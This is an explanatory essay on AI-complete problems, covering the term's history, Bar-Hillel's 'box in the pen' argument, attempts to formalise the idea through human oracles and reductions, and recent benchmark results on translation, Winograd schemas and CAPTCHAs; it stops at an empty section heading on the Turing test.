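# AI-complete problems and the capabilities general intelligence would need

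## What "AI-complete" means and where the term came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete when they believe that solving it requires intelligence as general as a human's. Many people use "AI-hard" to mean the same thing. Translating a novel is a typical candidate. The reasoning is that the right choice of a word might depend on almost anything a person knows, so a method made only for translation could not do the whole job, even with a large dictionary and a good grammar. The kind of machine these problems are thought to require is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI). It would match humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks and which humans.

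People who call a problem AI-complete are usually expressing a belief and seldom offer a proof. Several researchers have tried to define the term mathematically, but according to the short definition on LessWrong, a discussion site read by many people who work on AI, it is still used mainly to convey the kind of difficulty a problem poses.

### The word and its history

The best-known early definition comes from the Jargon File, a lexicon of programmers' slang. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, reprints the entry as it stood on March 22, 1991. A problem is AI-complete, on that definition, if its solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the synthesis of a human-level intelligence. Such a problem is "just too hard". (Philosophers use "strong AI" differently. For them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* article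 explains, it is the thesis that some artificial computation really is thought.)

The entry gives two examples. The Vision Problem is to build a machine that sees as well as a person. The Natural Language Problem is to build one that understands and speaks a language "as well as a human". Every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the work seemed to need, even though both abilities look like components that could be built separately.

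The January 3 version of The Jargon File (1991) has no entry for *AI-complete*, so someone added it between then and March 22. The wording hardly changed after that, apart from the year. Where the original had 1991, the copy on Cool Jargon of the Day has "so far (1996)" and the Jargon File's *AI-complete* page has "so far (2003)".

Writers usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete". The source for this is *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988), a conference paper that John Mallery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed from a master's thesis in political science. Erik Mueller had already used the term in a 1987 dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, on programs that daydream. Mueller called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem", which suggests that the phrase was already familiar, and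 added that solving any one problem in AI would bring solutions to all the others.

Expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules within a narrow field, were prominent in these years. They did well on restricted versions of hard problems but badly outside them. Mallery complained that they could neither recognize when a task went beyond their knowledge nor learn to cope with it. He pointed to stock-trading programs that amplified a price trend because they lacked the common sense to see that prices had passed any reasonable level. If every narrow program fails outside its field because it lacks some piece of ordinary understanding, it is natural to suspect that the fields are not really separate.

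### Shapiro's four areas

The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro put this suspicion into a reference work. In the 1992 edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* Shapiro named four whole areas of research as AI-complete, and Yampolskiy quotes the reason for each:

- Natural language understanding, because understanding a language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so that a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.
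- Problem solving, because one can describe anything that AI researchers study as a problem to solve.
- Knowledge representation and reasoning, because storing knowledge explicitly and deriving more from it is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.
- Vision, because interpreting an image correctly may take general intelligence, provided that one takes "interpreting" broadly enough.

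In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later revision of the article, Shapiro added learning and robotics. The case for learning is the neatest of the six. If someone built the ultimate learning machine, they could send it to school, where it would acquire general intelligence. Robotics qualifies because an intelligent robot must adapt to new circumstances, which requires problem solving and learning.

These reasons are not equally good. Problem solving is on the list by definition, since Shapiro defined the area so broadly that it contains all the others. Vision is there because of the proviso about "interpreting". A system that finds the edges of objects, or tells cats from dogs, interprets images in some sense, and nobody would argue that this takes human-level intelligence, but explaining why the people in a photograph are embarrassed might. So whether "vision" is AI-complete depends a good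 deal on how broadly one defines the word. Only the argument about language rests on a finding, which is that programs without knowledge of the world kept misunderstanding sentences.

### What the analogy with NP-completeness borrows

"AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take. For example, a host might need to seat two hundred wedding guests at ten large tables so that no two guests who have quarreled share one. The host can quickly check a finished plan against a list of quarrels, but with every known method that always works, the number of steps needed to find a plan can grow extremely fast as the guest list grows. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP. The seating problem is in NP, and any other problem in NP can be efficiently rewritten as a seating problem whose answer gives the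 answer to the original. Computer scientists call such a rewriting a reduction, and a problem with both properties is NP-complete. A fast method for seating guests would therefore also be a fast method for a huge range of scheduling, packing and routing problems. No one has found such a method or proved that none exists.

AI researchers took from this the idea that solving one hard problem would solve the others, but they did not take the proofs. In 1972, Richard Karp made NP-completeness a working tool by giving explicit reductions to show that 21 different problems had the property. When the Jargon File entry appeared, nobody had a comparable method for turning an arbitrary photograph into a passage to translate. The evidence that vision and language were one problem was that people working on each had run into the same difficulties.

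The two problems are also hard in different ways. The seating problem can be solved by trying every arrangement, but this is slow. In 1991, nobody could write down a method for solving the Natural Language Problem, even a slow one, or say exactly what would count as success. Shapiro points out that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can be none for a program.

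AI-completeness, like NP-completeness, describes a problem in its full generality, and many particular cases of such a problem can be easy. A telephone system that handles questions about train times deals with language, but we can learn little from its success about language in general.

### "The box was in the pen"

The argument behind the language example is about thirty years older than the Jargon File entry. In the 1950s, researchers and the agencies that funded them hoped for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, set out to show that their effort was wasted, using a four-sentence children's story. Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The third sentence of the story is "The box was in the pen."

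Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. French has a different word for each, so a translator into French has to choose. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and both fit after "in the".

In a 1949 memorandum, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed that a word's meaning will become clear if you look at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers, for whom the text was written, and that Weaver had applied it to computers without noticing the difference. The pen in "The pen was in the inkstand" is for writing, but in "The inkstand was in the pen" it is an enclosure. Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that only registers which words occur near "pen" must treat the sentences alike and get one of them wrong.

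A human reader uses size to decide which kind of pen is meant. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen. The reader does this without noticing, but it takes two facts about the sizes of objects, a third fact that a thing in another thing has to fit inside it, and an inference that joins them.

Bar-Hillel based his argument on size alone, but purpose supports the same reading, since a playpen is a likely place for a toy box. In other sentences, the reader has to rely on purpose entirely. A small metal spring would fit into either kind of pen, so a reader who meets "The spring was in the pen" needs to know what ballpoint pens have inside them. The inference from size also assumes ordinary circumstances. Bar-Hillel conceded that the paragraph could come from a fairy tale or a dream, where a box could be small enough to fit in a writing pen, so a reader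 who relies on size has also judged what kind of story this is.

All of this is part of working out what the sentence means, which comes before translation proper, as Bar-Hillel pointed out. The example therefore applies well beyond translation. A program that answers questions about the story, or a robot sent to fetch the box, has to make the same choice.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues answered that the machine could be given the knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that this would mean supplying it with a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. A machine might conceivably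 do the same, but in 1960 nobody had seriously proposed a way to make one draw such inferences when a person would.

Bar-Hillel also warned that partial success could make machine translation look closer to finished than it was. If a Russian sentence has twenty words, many with more than one English rendering, there may be tens of thousands of possible combinations. A program might reduce the uncertainty to four words with three renderings each, leaving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. But Bar-Hillel thought the last fifth of the job would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that a few percent would stay out of reach whatever anyone did. His warning covered all words whose immediate neighbors do not settle their meaning, so it did not depend on the pen example.

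Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a scientific article might contain none. His argument only required that they occur sometimes, since a translation service would then need a human editor to match a qualified human translator. The example is a good argument that *flawless* translation requires an open-ended stock of knowledge, because for almost any fact one can invent a sentence whose translation depends on it. It is a weaker argument about competent professional translation, since professionals also make mistakes. It also leaves open how a machine might acquire the knowledge. Bar-Hillel imagined that people would have to supply it, but present-day systems learn much of it from text and do translate. His forecast that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" has therefore failed, but the choice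 does take knowledge of the world, as he observed.

### Three claims under one label

Someone who calls a task AI-complete is usually making three claims at once:

- The task needs general intelligence.
- Solving one such task solves them all.
- No special-purpose technique will do.

The Jargon File definition amounts to the first of these. Mueller's remark about daydreaming expresses the second, as does Shapiro's definition, which makes solving an AI-complete area equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. Most people mean the third when they use the label to warn a colleague off a project. The three are easy to confuse, but any of them can be true while another is false.

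Even if translating as well as a person does requires general intelligence, solving translation might not solve every other problem. A blind person can translate well, and a machine might likewise understand language at a human level but have no vision.

If every AI-complete task could be converted into every other, a modest program that solved one could be used to solve them all, and none would require general intelligence. Complexity theorists have similarly proved that the seating problem and its relatives are equivalent, but they don't know whether a fast method exists for solving them.

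City driving may be an example of a task that no special-purpose technique can solve but that still requires much less than the full range of human abilities. It involves seeing, guessing what other people are about to do, and planning, so a single technique is unlikely to be enough. But a driver does not have to be able to draft a will or learn Portuguese.

The opposite case, where a task does need general intelligence and a narrow-looking technique supplies it, matters most for AI today because of how developers build language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training) that learns to predict text and usually gets further training to follow instructions, reason and act. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a large body of data. Later stages often use reinforcement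 learning, which is training by trial and reward. Predicting the next word is about as narrow a goal as one could set. If it still produces a system with broad abilities, then a technique can have a special-purpose goal without having a special-purpose result, and a claim about special-purpose techniques has to specify whether it concerns the goal or the result.

All three claims are worth testing only if a machine's success can count against them, which the field's habits make difficult. Shapiro recalls an old definition of AI as the attempt to make computers do what, until recently, only people could do. He calls it self-defeating because a task stops counting as AI once a program masters it. James Slagle's program SAINT, which solved calculus problems at the level of first-year students, was considered AI at the time, but many people stopped counting such programs as AI once commercial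 software could do far more. If people likewise withdraw the label "AI-complete" from each task a machine manages, no machine's success can count against the claims.

Researchers guard against this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules, all fixed in advance. A system's score on a benchmark stays the same even if people later change what they call intelligence. But the tasks may not fairly represent what it takes to see, or to understand a language, "as well as a human".

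## Attempts to define AI-completeness mathematically

Proving that translation or vision is AI-complete requires a precise definition of AI-completeness. Computer scientists published four proposals between 2003 and 2012. All of them measure a problem by what people can do, and the last is modeled most closely on NP-completeness.

### Hardness by agreement

The first proposal came from computer security. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford were working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and needed problems that people can solve but programs can't. Their 2003 paper, which Yampolskiy quotes, defines an AI problem as having three parts: a set of instances *S*, a probability distribution *D* over those instances, and a function *f* that gives the right answer to each. If the puzzle is to read a distorted word, *S* contains the distorted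 images, *D* describes how often the website produces each one, and *f* gives the word in the image.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" requires that some fraction of people be able to answer instances of an AI problem correctly with a probability above a threshold, δ. A program solves the problem if it answers correctly with a probability of at least δ and never takes longer than a time limit, τ. The problem is hard if no current program does this and "the AI community agrees it is hard" to find one that would.

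Yampolskiy observes that this definition decides hardness by democratic consensus and ignores how long people take. The word "current" also ties hardness to a date, so a problem can stop being hard without changing. That is adequate for a website, which only has to keep out existing programs. But the definition doesn't relate hard problems to one another, so it leaves out the idea that solving one would solve the rest. It also measures average performance. If δ is 95 percent, a translation program could get every sentence like "The box was in the pen" wrong and still pass, as long as such sentences are rare.

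### Counting human and machine work

In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) extended the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that it can pause during a calculation to send a question to a human. They call the human a "human oracle", since an oracle in complexity theory is a component that supplies answers. They measure a problem's complexity as a pair of quantities, the work the human does and the work the machine does, each as a function of the problem's size, *n*.

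A summary posted in 2009 lists the amounts of work they calculated. O(1) means a fixed amount, O(*n*) means an amount that grows at most in proportion to *n*, and so on.

| Problem | Human work | Machine work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | O(1) | polynomial in *n* |
| Turing test of *n* sentences, human remembers the conversation | O(*n*) | O(*n*) |
| The same, machine resends the conversation each time | O(*n*) | O(*n*²) |
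| The same, counting the human's reading time | O(*n*²) | O(*n*²) |
| Classifying images, human only | O(*n*) | O(*n*) |
| Classifying images with less human help | O(log *n*) | O(*n* log *n*) |

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with either a person or a program, and the program passes if the judge can't reliably tell which it is. The table contains squared terms because, if the human forgets everything between questions, the machine has to send one sentence, then two, then three, which makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sentences in all.

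Printed text needs only a fixed amount of human help however long it is, while the Turing test needs a human at every turn. This comparison is useful for showing which problem machines were closer to handling alone. But each pair describes the human and machine work required by one particular method. The two rows on images show that a better method can shift work from the human to the machine, and a program that passed the Turing test by itself would need no human help. Unless someone proves that no method can manage with less human help, the table measures how good existing methods are more than how hard the problems are.

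Shahaf and Amir also described more realistic oracles. One takes longer over some questions than others, one is right only with a certain probability, and one responds to payment, because people do better work when paid. In *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (2014), Crouser, Hescott and Chang later used a human oracle to compare existing systems that combine human and machine work.

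Amir's larger aim was to relate the basic problems of AI to each other. According to the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, he thought that researchers who split these problems into parts and solved each one separately were missing the core difficulty. One of his examples is a picture of a chair hanging in mid-air, which people immediately recognize as nonsensical.

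In 2010, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz sorted problems into three groups. AGI-bound problems require human-level intelligence, AGI-hard problems are at least as hard as any AGI-bound one, and the rest are of no interest to people trying to build AGI. However, one must already know whether translation requires human-level intelligence to classify it, so the scheme cannot answer that question.

### Yampolskiy's definitions

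Yampolskiy's human oracle takes a string of text or data and returns another. It comes in two versions. HumanBest can compute anything that all human minds together could compute, and HumanAverage returns the average human decision. Any problem the oracle can solve is an AI problem. The other definitions use polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, which is what complexity theorists usually count as efficient:

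- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a program can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not people can solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a program could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

An exchange from 2007 shows why AI-hard and AI-complete problems differ. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, wrote that nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. He offered as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, a formal language that can express most of mathematics, is true under every interpretation. No algorithm can do this for all sentences. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem looks AI-hard but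 could be AI-complete only if people can compute things that no algorithm can.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. It is an AI problem because people can take it. Any other AI problem can be converted into it by putting the problem to the contestant as a written question and treating the oracle's solution as the answer the judge expects. Copying out a question takes very little time, so both conditions seem to hold.

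However, a program can pass a Turing test without solving the problem the judge poses. If the judge asks for a translation of a page of Portuguese, most people will say that they don't know Portuguese. A program that says the same is behaving like a person without translating anything. The argument works if the judge expects the answer HumanBest would give, but then the contestant has to match the best of humanity on every subject, and any real person would fail.

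A program with access to a perfect question answerer could pass the Turing test by forwarding each of the judge's remarks and returning the reply. Yampolskiy requires that questions be able to draw on earlier ones, because he thought machines could already handle stand-alone questions. His example was IBM's Watson, which had done very well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* But a program can paste the whole conversation into one long question, as Shahaf and Amir's machine does when it resends the conversation. Watson's success showed that quiz questions are easier than questions in general, whether or not those general questions stand alone.

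For speech understanding, the reduction uses text-to-speech software to read each question aloud, as Shahaf and Amir had done earlier. It requires a speech system that answers the questions it hears, since one that only transcribed speech, even perfectly, would just return the text of the question. As with vision, the result depends on how much one includes in "understanding".

Yampolskiy classifies programming as AI-hard, defining it as turning a description in ordinary language into code that meets all the requirements. These include unstated ones, such as the expectation that a tic-tac-toe program will move within a minute. A perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by writing, for each remark, a program that responds as an average human would. Each program could be a single line that prints a fixed reply, so the only hard part is choosing the reply.

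He argues that programming is not AI-complete because people can't complete every programming assignment, and gives "Write a program to pass Turing Test" as an example. That example only shows what programmers couldn't do in 2012. A permanent example would be writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist.

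### Does a chess position hold too little information?

Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position can encode only limited information. As a rule of thumb, he says, an AI-complete problem must be able to encode any question a judge might ask, and its solution must provide the answer.

He is right that a chess position contains little information. There are roughly 10^44 legal positions, so specifying one takes log₂(10^44), or about 146 bits. At the usual 8 bits per character, that is 18 characters of text, too few for the sentence "The box was in the pen".

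However, this doesn't show that chess isn't AI-complete. Yampolskiy's definition of AI-hard allows a reduction to query the oracle any number of times within polynomial time, and ten positions carry ten times as much information as one.

A better argument against chess being AI-complete is that it has a finite number of positions. In principle, someone could list the best move in every position, and a program could play perfectly by consulting the list. The list would be enormous, but its size would be fixed, and complexity theory ignores fixed amounts of time and memory. So if every AI problem reduced to chess, a program with the list could solve every AI problem in polynomial time without human help. Chess is therefore not AI-complete unless efficient programs can do everything people can.

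This argument also excludes the Turing test. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that people decide whether they are talking to a person after a limited exchange, for which he generously allows 10^20 bits. A table of every possible conversation up to that length, with a human reply at each point, would not fit in the observable universe. But it is finite, and a program that looked up its replies in the table would pass the test.

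One could rescue the test by letting conversations grow without limit. Aaronson is unsure that this makes sense, because the test depends on humans, whose capacity for conversation is finite. If conversations can grow, it would be fair to let the chessboard grow too. A position on a large enough board can encode a text of any length, but nobody thinks that playing on it requires everyday knowledge, such as what a playpen is.

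Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, the message that began the mailing-list discussion, excludes games differently. He calls a problem AI-complete if the *methods* used to build a solver for it would also work for building solvers of every other problem that requires intelligence, even if the solver itself is useless elsewhere. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, because knowing how to build a perfect player doesn't tell us how to build a machine that produces original mathematics. Chow thought Othello didn't qualify either, since programs had overtaken people by combining a few strategic ideas with a great deal of search, and he thought the same was happening in chess. Go programs were still "hopelessly bad", but he conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete.

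This definition is less exact than Yampolskiy's but closer to the claim that special-purpose techniques cannot solve AI-complete problems. Its weakness is that a problem may have several kinds of solver, and only some of them may use methods that carry over to other problems.

### Who is the human oracle?

A mathematical function gives exactly one output for each input, but people can give different answers to the same question. If two good readers disagree about which translation of a poem is better, HumanBest needs a rule for choosing between them, and Yampolskiy gives none. HumanAverage has a rule, but the average of two sentences is hard to define. Most people can't read Portuguese, so the typical response to a page of it would not be a translation. Yampolskiy suggests combining people's answers, since a crowd's combined estimate of a quantity can be better than most of its members' estimates.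 This is sensible for quantities but not for proofs or poems.

It is also unclear which tools the human may use, and the choice affects which problems count as solvable by people. Yampolskiy allows a computer to change the format of a question, for example by playing a string of bits as a video, but not to do anything else, because the oracle would then be part machine. Aaronson raises a similar question about pencil and paper. With enough of both, a patient person could carry out any polynomial-time algorithm by hand, so a rule that allows them but forbids a computer is hard to justify.

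### Reductions that only copy the question

Even with a well-defined oracle, the reduction to the Turing test does little more than copy a problem and leave whoever answers to solve it. This is formally allowed, and complexity theorists can also write down an NP-complete problem that includes the rest of NP almost by definition. But NP-completeness became informative when researchers linked thousands of problems that nobody had designed to contain one another. Yampolskiy's versions of question answering and speech understanding accept any question from the start, so it isn't surprising that every question fits into them.

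Aaronson describes the opposite fault, in which the converting program is too powerful. Suppose someone defined the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, by copying the definition of NP-completeness. Every problem in P would qualify, because the converting program could solve it without the oracle. Complexity theorists therefore require a weaker converting program, such as one with very little working memory.

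Yampolskiy allows the converting program to run in polynomial time. If efficient programs can do everything people can, the converting program can solve any AI problem without the oracle, and every AI problem becomes AI-complete, including tic-tac-toe. The definition therefore separates hard problems from easy ones only if efficient human-level AI is impossible. This is awkward because the label is supposed to identify problems that require human-level AI. Placing tighter limits on the converting program would help, but researchers would then have to find reductions that meet them.

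Completeness also concerns only questions and answers, so it can't show how a solver works inside. Aaronson's giant table would pass the Turing test without reasoning. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass the test without understanding. Several of his critics replied that such a table is too large to exist, and that a program small enough to exist would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but doesn't take a position on what it implies about consciousness. The reply gives a reason to expect general intelligence inside a practical solver, but that reason depends on the solver being small, and size is not part of Yampolskiy's definition.

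Kristina Šekrst, in a 2020 book chapter, doubted that even polynomial-time solutions to AI-complete problems would amount to AGI. One reason to share the doubt is that a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, as in Aaronson's example of one that takes *n*^10000 steps. Another is that Yampolskiy's oracle only receives and returns strings, so a machine could match it and still be unable to do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

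### A proof that learning to be human-like is infeasible?

Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with the suggestion that a program with human abilities might exist and run efficiently, yet be practically impossible to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) presented what they described as a proof that creating human-like AI is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow beyond any practical limit as situations become more complex.

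They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample examples of what people do in different situations. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behavior *b*. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program *A*, no larger than a given size, that behaves somewhat like a person. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviors and *B*ₛ the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, the program must satisfy

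Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behavior at random. If people might show ten of 1,000 possible behaviors, that chance is 1 percent, and a program that picked one of the ten 1.1 percent of the time could be good enough. The method only has to succeed with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

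The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could use it as follows:

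1. Give the method the samples, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behavior.
2. Test the resulting program on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible under standard but unproved assumptions about computation. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that Dr. Ingenia has no such method. They infer that existing AI systems, however impressive they look, are "decoys" that don't approximate human behavior even roughly. They also argue that building the mind in pieces would not help, because an efficient way to build and join the pieces would be an efficient way to build the whole.

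Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the first step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behavior, but the proof gives it samples from an arbitrary distribution, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on the arbitrary distribution, and then there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no efficient method can learn from *every* distribution that a program can efficiently sample. Researchers already knew of such limits. Aaronson's essay, for example, explains that if modern cryptography is secure, there are rules that no efficient learner can work out from examples.

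Seating wedding guests is NP-complete, but it would be the same mistake to conclude that seating two hundred guests is hard when there has been only one quarrel among them. Guerzhoy adds that the mathematics of the proof stays the same if one replaces "human behavior" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no program can learn to label those photographs, but programs have already learned to do so.

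Human behavior has a great deal of structure. For instance, people playing chess mostly make legal moves. A learning method can succeed because its built-in preferences suit the data, as those of convolutional neural networks suit natural images. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't ruled out a method whose preferences suit human behavior, though nobody has shown that one must exist. They made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in other ways, but this doesn't help their argument, because they also made it harder by requiring the method to work on any data at all.

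Guerzhoy considers a possible repair. People can follow algorithms, so some of what they do may be as unpredictable as the output of a good cipher. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner could predict the result, but few people would call a machine less human-like for failing to. The learner's task may also become much easier if the person works on paper and the data include the intermediate steps. A successful repair would require behavior that is provably unlearnable and also matters to being human-like. It would also need a mathematical description of how people behave, which the human oracle lacks too.

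The objection defeats the claim that the theorem rules out human-like AI, but Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't prove such AI is possible. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published his reply in 2026. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard assumptions about computation are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument counts against the broad claim that creating human-level intelligence is infeasible, but not against the narrower claim that no efficient method can learn to imitate people from examples, because evolution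 did not work from a record of human behavior.

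## What became of the tasks once called AI-complete

None of these definitions has settled whether translation, vision or any other real task is AI-complete. Machines' progress on each task is another kind of evidence, because if solving one solves them all, a system that masters one should soon master the others.

### Translation

Bar-Hillel predicted in 1960 that a machine would always need a human editor to match a qualified translator. The Conference on Machine Translation compares the two directly in a yearly competition. In 2025, professional annotators marked the errors in human and machine translations of whole documents (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Human translations made the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, won in 14 pairs.

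Fiction, the classic example of text that needs a human translator, was the easiest material in the competition. The organizers chose the hardest documents they could find for news, speech and social media, but didn't have enough fiction to do the same. Their English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan site, so the result is little evidence of how well machines would translate *Ulysses*.

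*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) collects texts that machines still translate incorrectly. Contributors wrote short texts, each with a correct translation and a few rules that any good translation must satisfy. A text qualified only if at least eight of ten automatic translations broke a rule. One text reads, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translation needs the word for male nurses, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used the word for female nurses. As in Bar-Hillel's playpen example, choosing the right word requires knowledge of the world, in this case of who can hold a men's record.

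On the 911 texts that Zouhar and colleagues selected for evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate about 2 percent. These figures don't describe everyday quality, because contributors chose the texts for their difficulty. When models could read the rules before translating, their average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent, though some rules nearly state the answer, such as that "babka" means a pastry here. When models had to write their own rules first, they reached only 13 percent. They could usually produce the right translation but had failed to notice the trap.

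People also miss these traps. When fluent annotators compared translations without seeing the rules, they gave the human versions 81 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave the human versions 91 and Gemini's 68.

### Word senses and Winograd schemas

Choosing between the two meanings of "pen" is an example of a task called word-sense disambiguation. Researchers usually test it by asking a system to pick the right sense of each word from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. For years, the best specialized systems scored between about 79 and 83 percent.

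Errors in the answer key were part of the obstacle. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review suspicious items, then changed 211 answers and removed 56 items that had no right answer. The best language model scores 95.6 percent on the corrected test, though choosing from a list gives it an advantage. A leading model still did worse than the lexicographers on the hardest items, where the lexicographers themselves often disagreed about WordNet's finest distinctions. That gap mostly disappeared when the researchers merged similar senses into broader ones.

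Winograd schemas test a similar kind of knowledge through pronouns. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, and named them after an example by Terry Winograd. The best-known one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Working this out takes the same knowledge as the box in the pen. Testers use one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time.

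At a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge competition, no system did much better than chance. By May 2019 the best score on the standard set of 273 sentences was 72.5 percent, and by November it was 90.1 percent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) concluded that solving the schemas had not produced common sense. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns in the schemas, because people use it to do so. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the test, also helped write the 2022 paper.

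Others had doubted this from the start. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

Older programs built specifically to work out what pronouns refer to do poorly on Winograd schemas. Yet *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that they beat language models on certain pronouns from real documents. This is a further reason to doubt that the schemas are simply the hardest cases of a single skill. If they were, a system that had mastered them should also do better than the older programs on easier cases.

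### Vision and CAPTCHAs

The Jargon File's Vision Problem is to build a system that sees as well as a person, and there is no agreed test for it. Programs label photographs well, but labeling is a small part of seeing. CAPTCHAs are a more definite test because their designers wanted puzzles that people can solve and programs can't.

Distorted text, the original kind of CAPTCHA, no longer separates people from machines. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models attempt ten types of CAPTCHA by operating a web page, and the five leading models read distorted text correctly 98 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall success rate, at 90 percent. Its lowest score was 56 percent, on a task that required clicking a series of icons in the right order. Weaker models misread the images, while stronger ones mostly read them correctly but lost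 track over a sequence of actions.

Song and colleagues also made five of the types harder, for instance by demanding more precise alignment or adding more confusing options. The average scores on those five types fell sharply:

| Model | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 24% |

People would presumably do worse on the harder puzzles too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models see differently from people. In another experiment, the page accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it also followed certain rules. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 to 24 percent on the eight puzzle types in that experiment, but that drop reflects mouse handling more than vision.

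A year earlier, the best AI agents scored 53 points below humans on the 20 types of puzzle in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). The two sets of puzzles differ, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress.

### The Turing test

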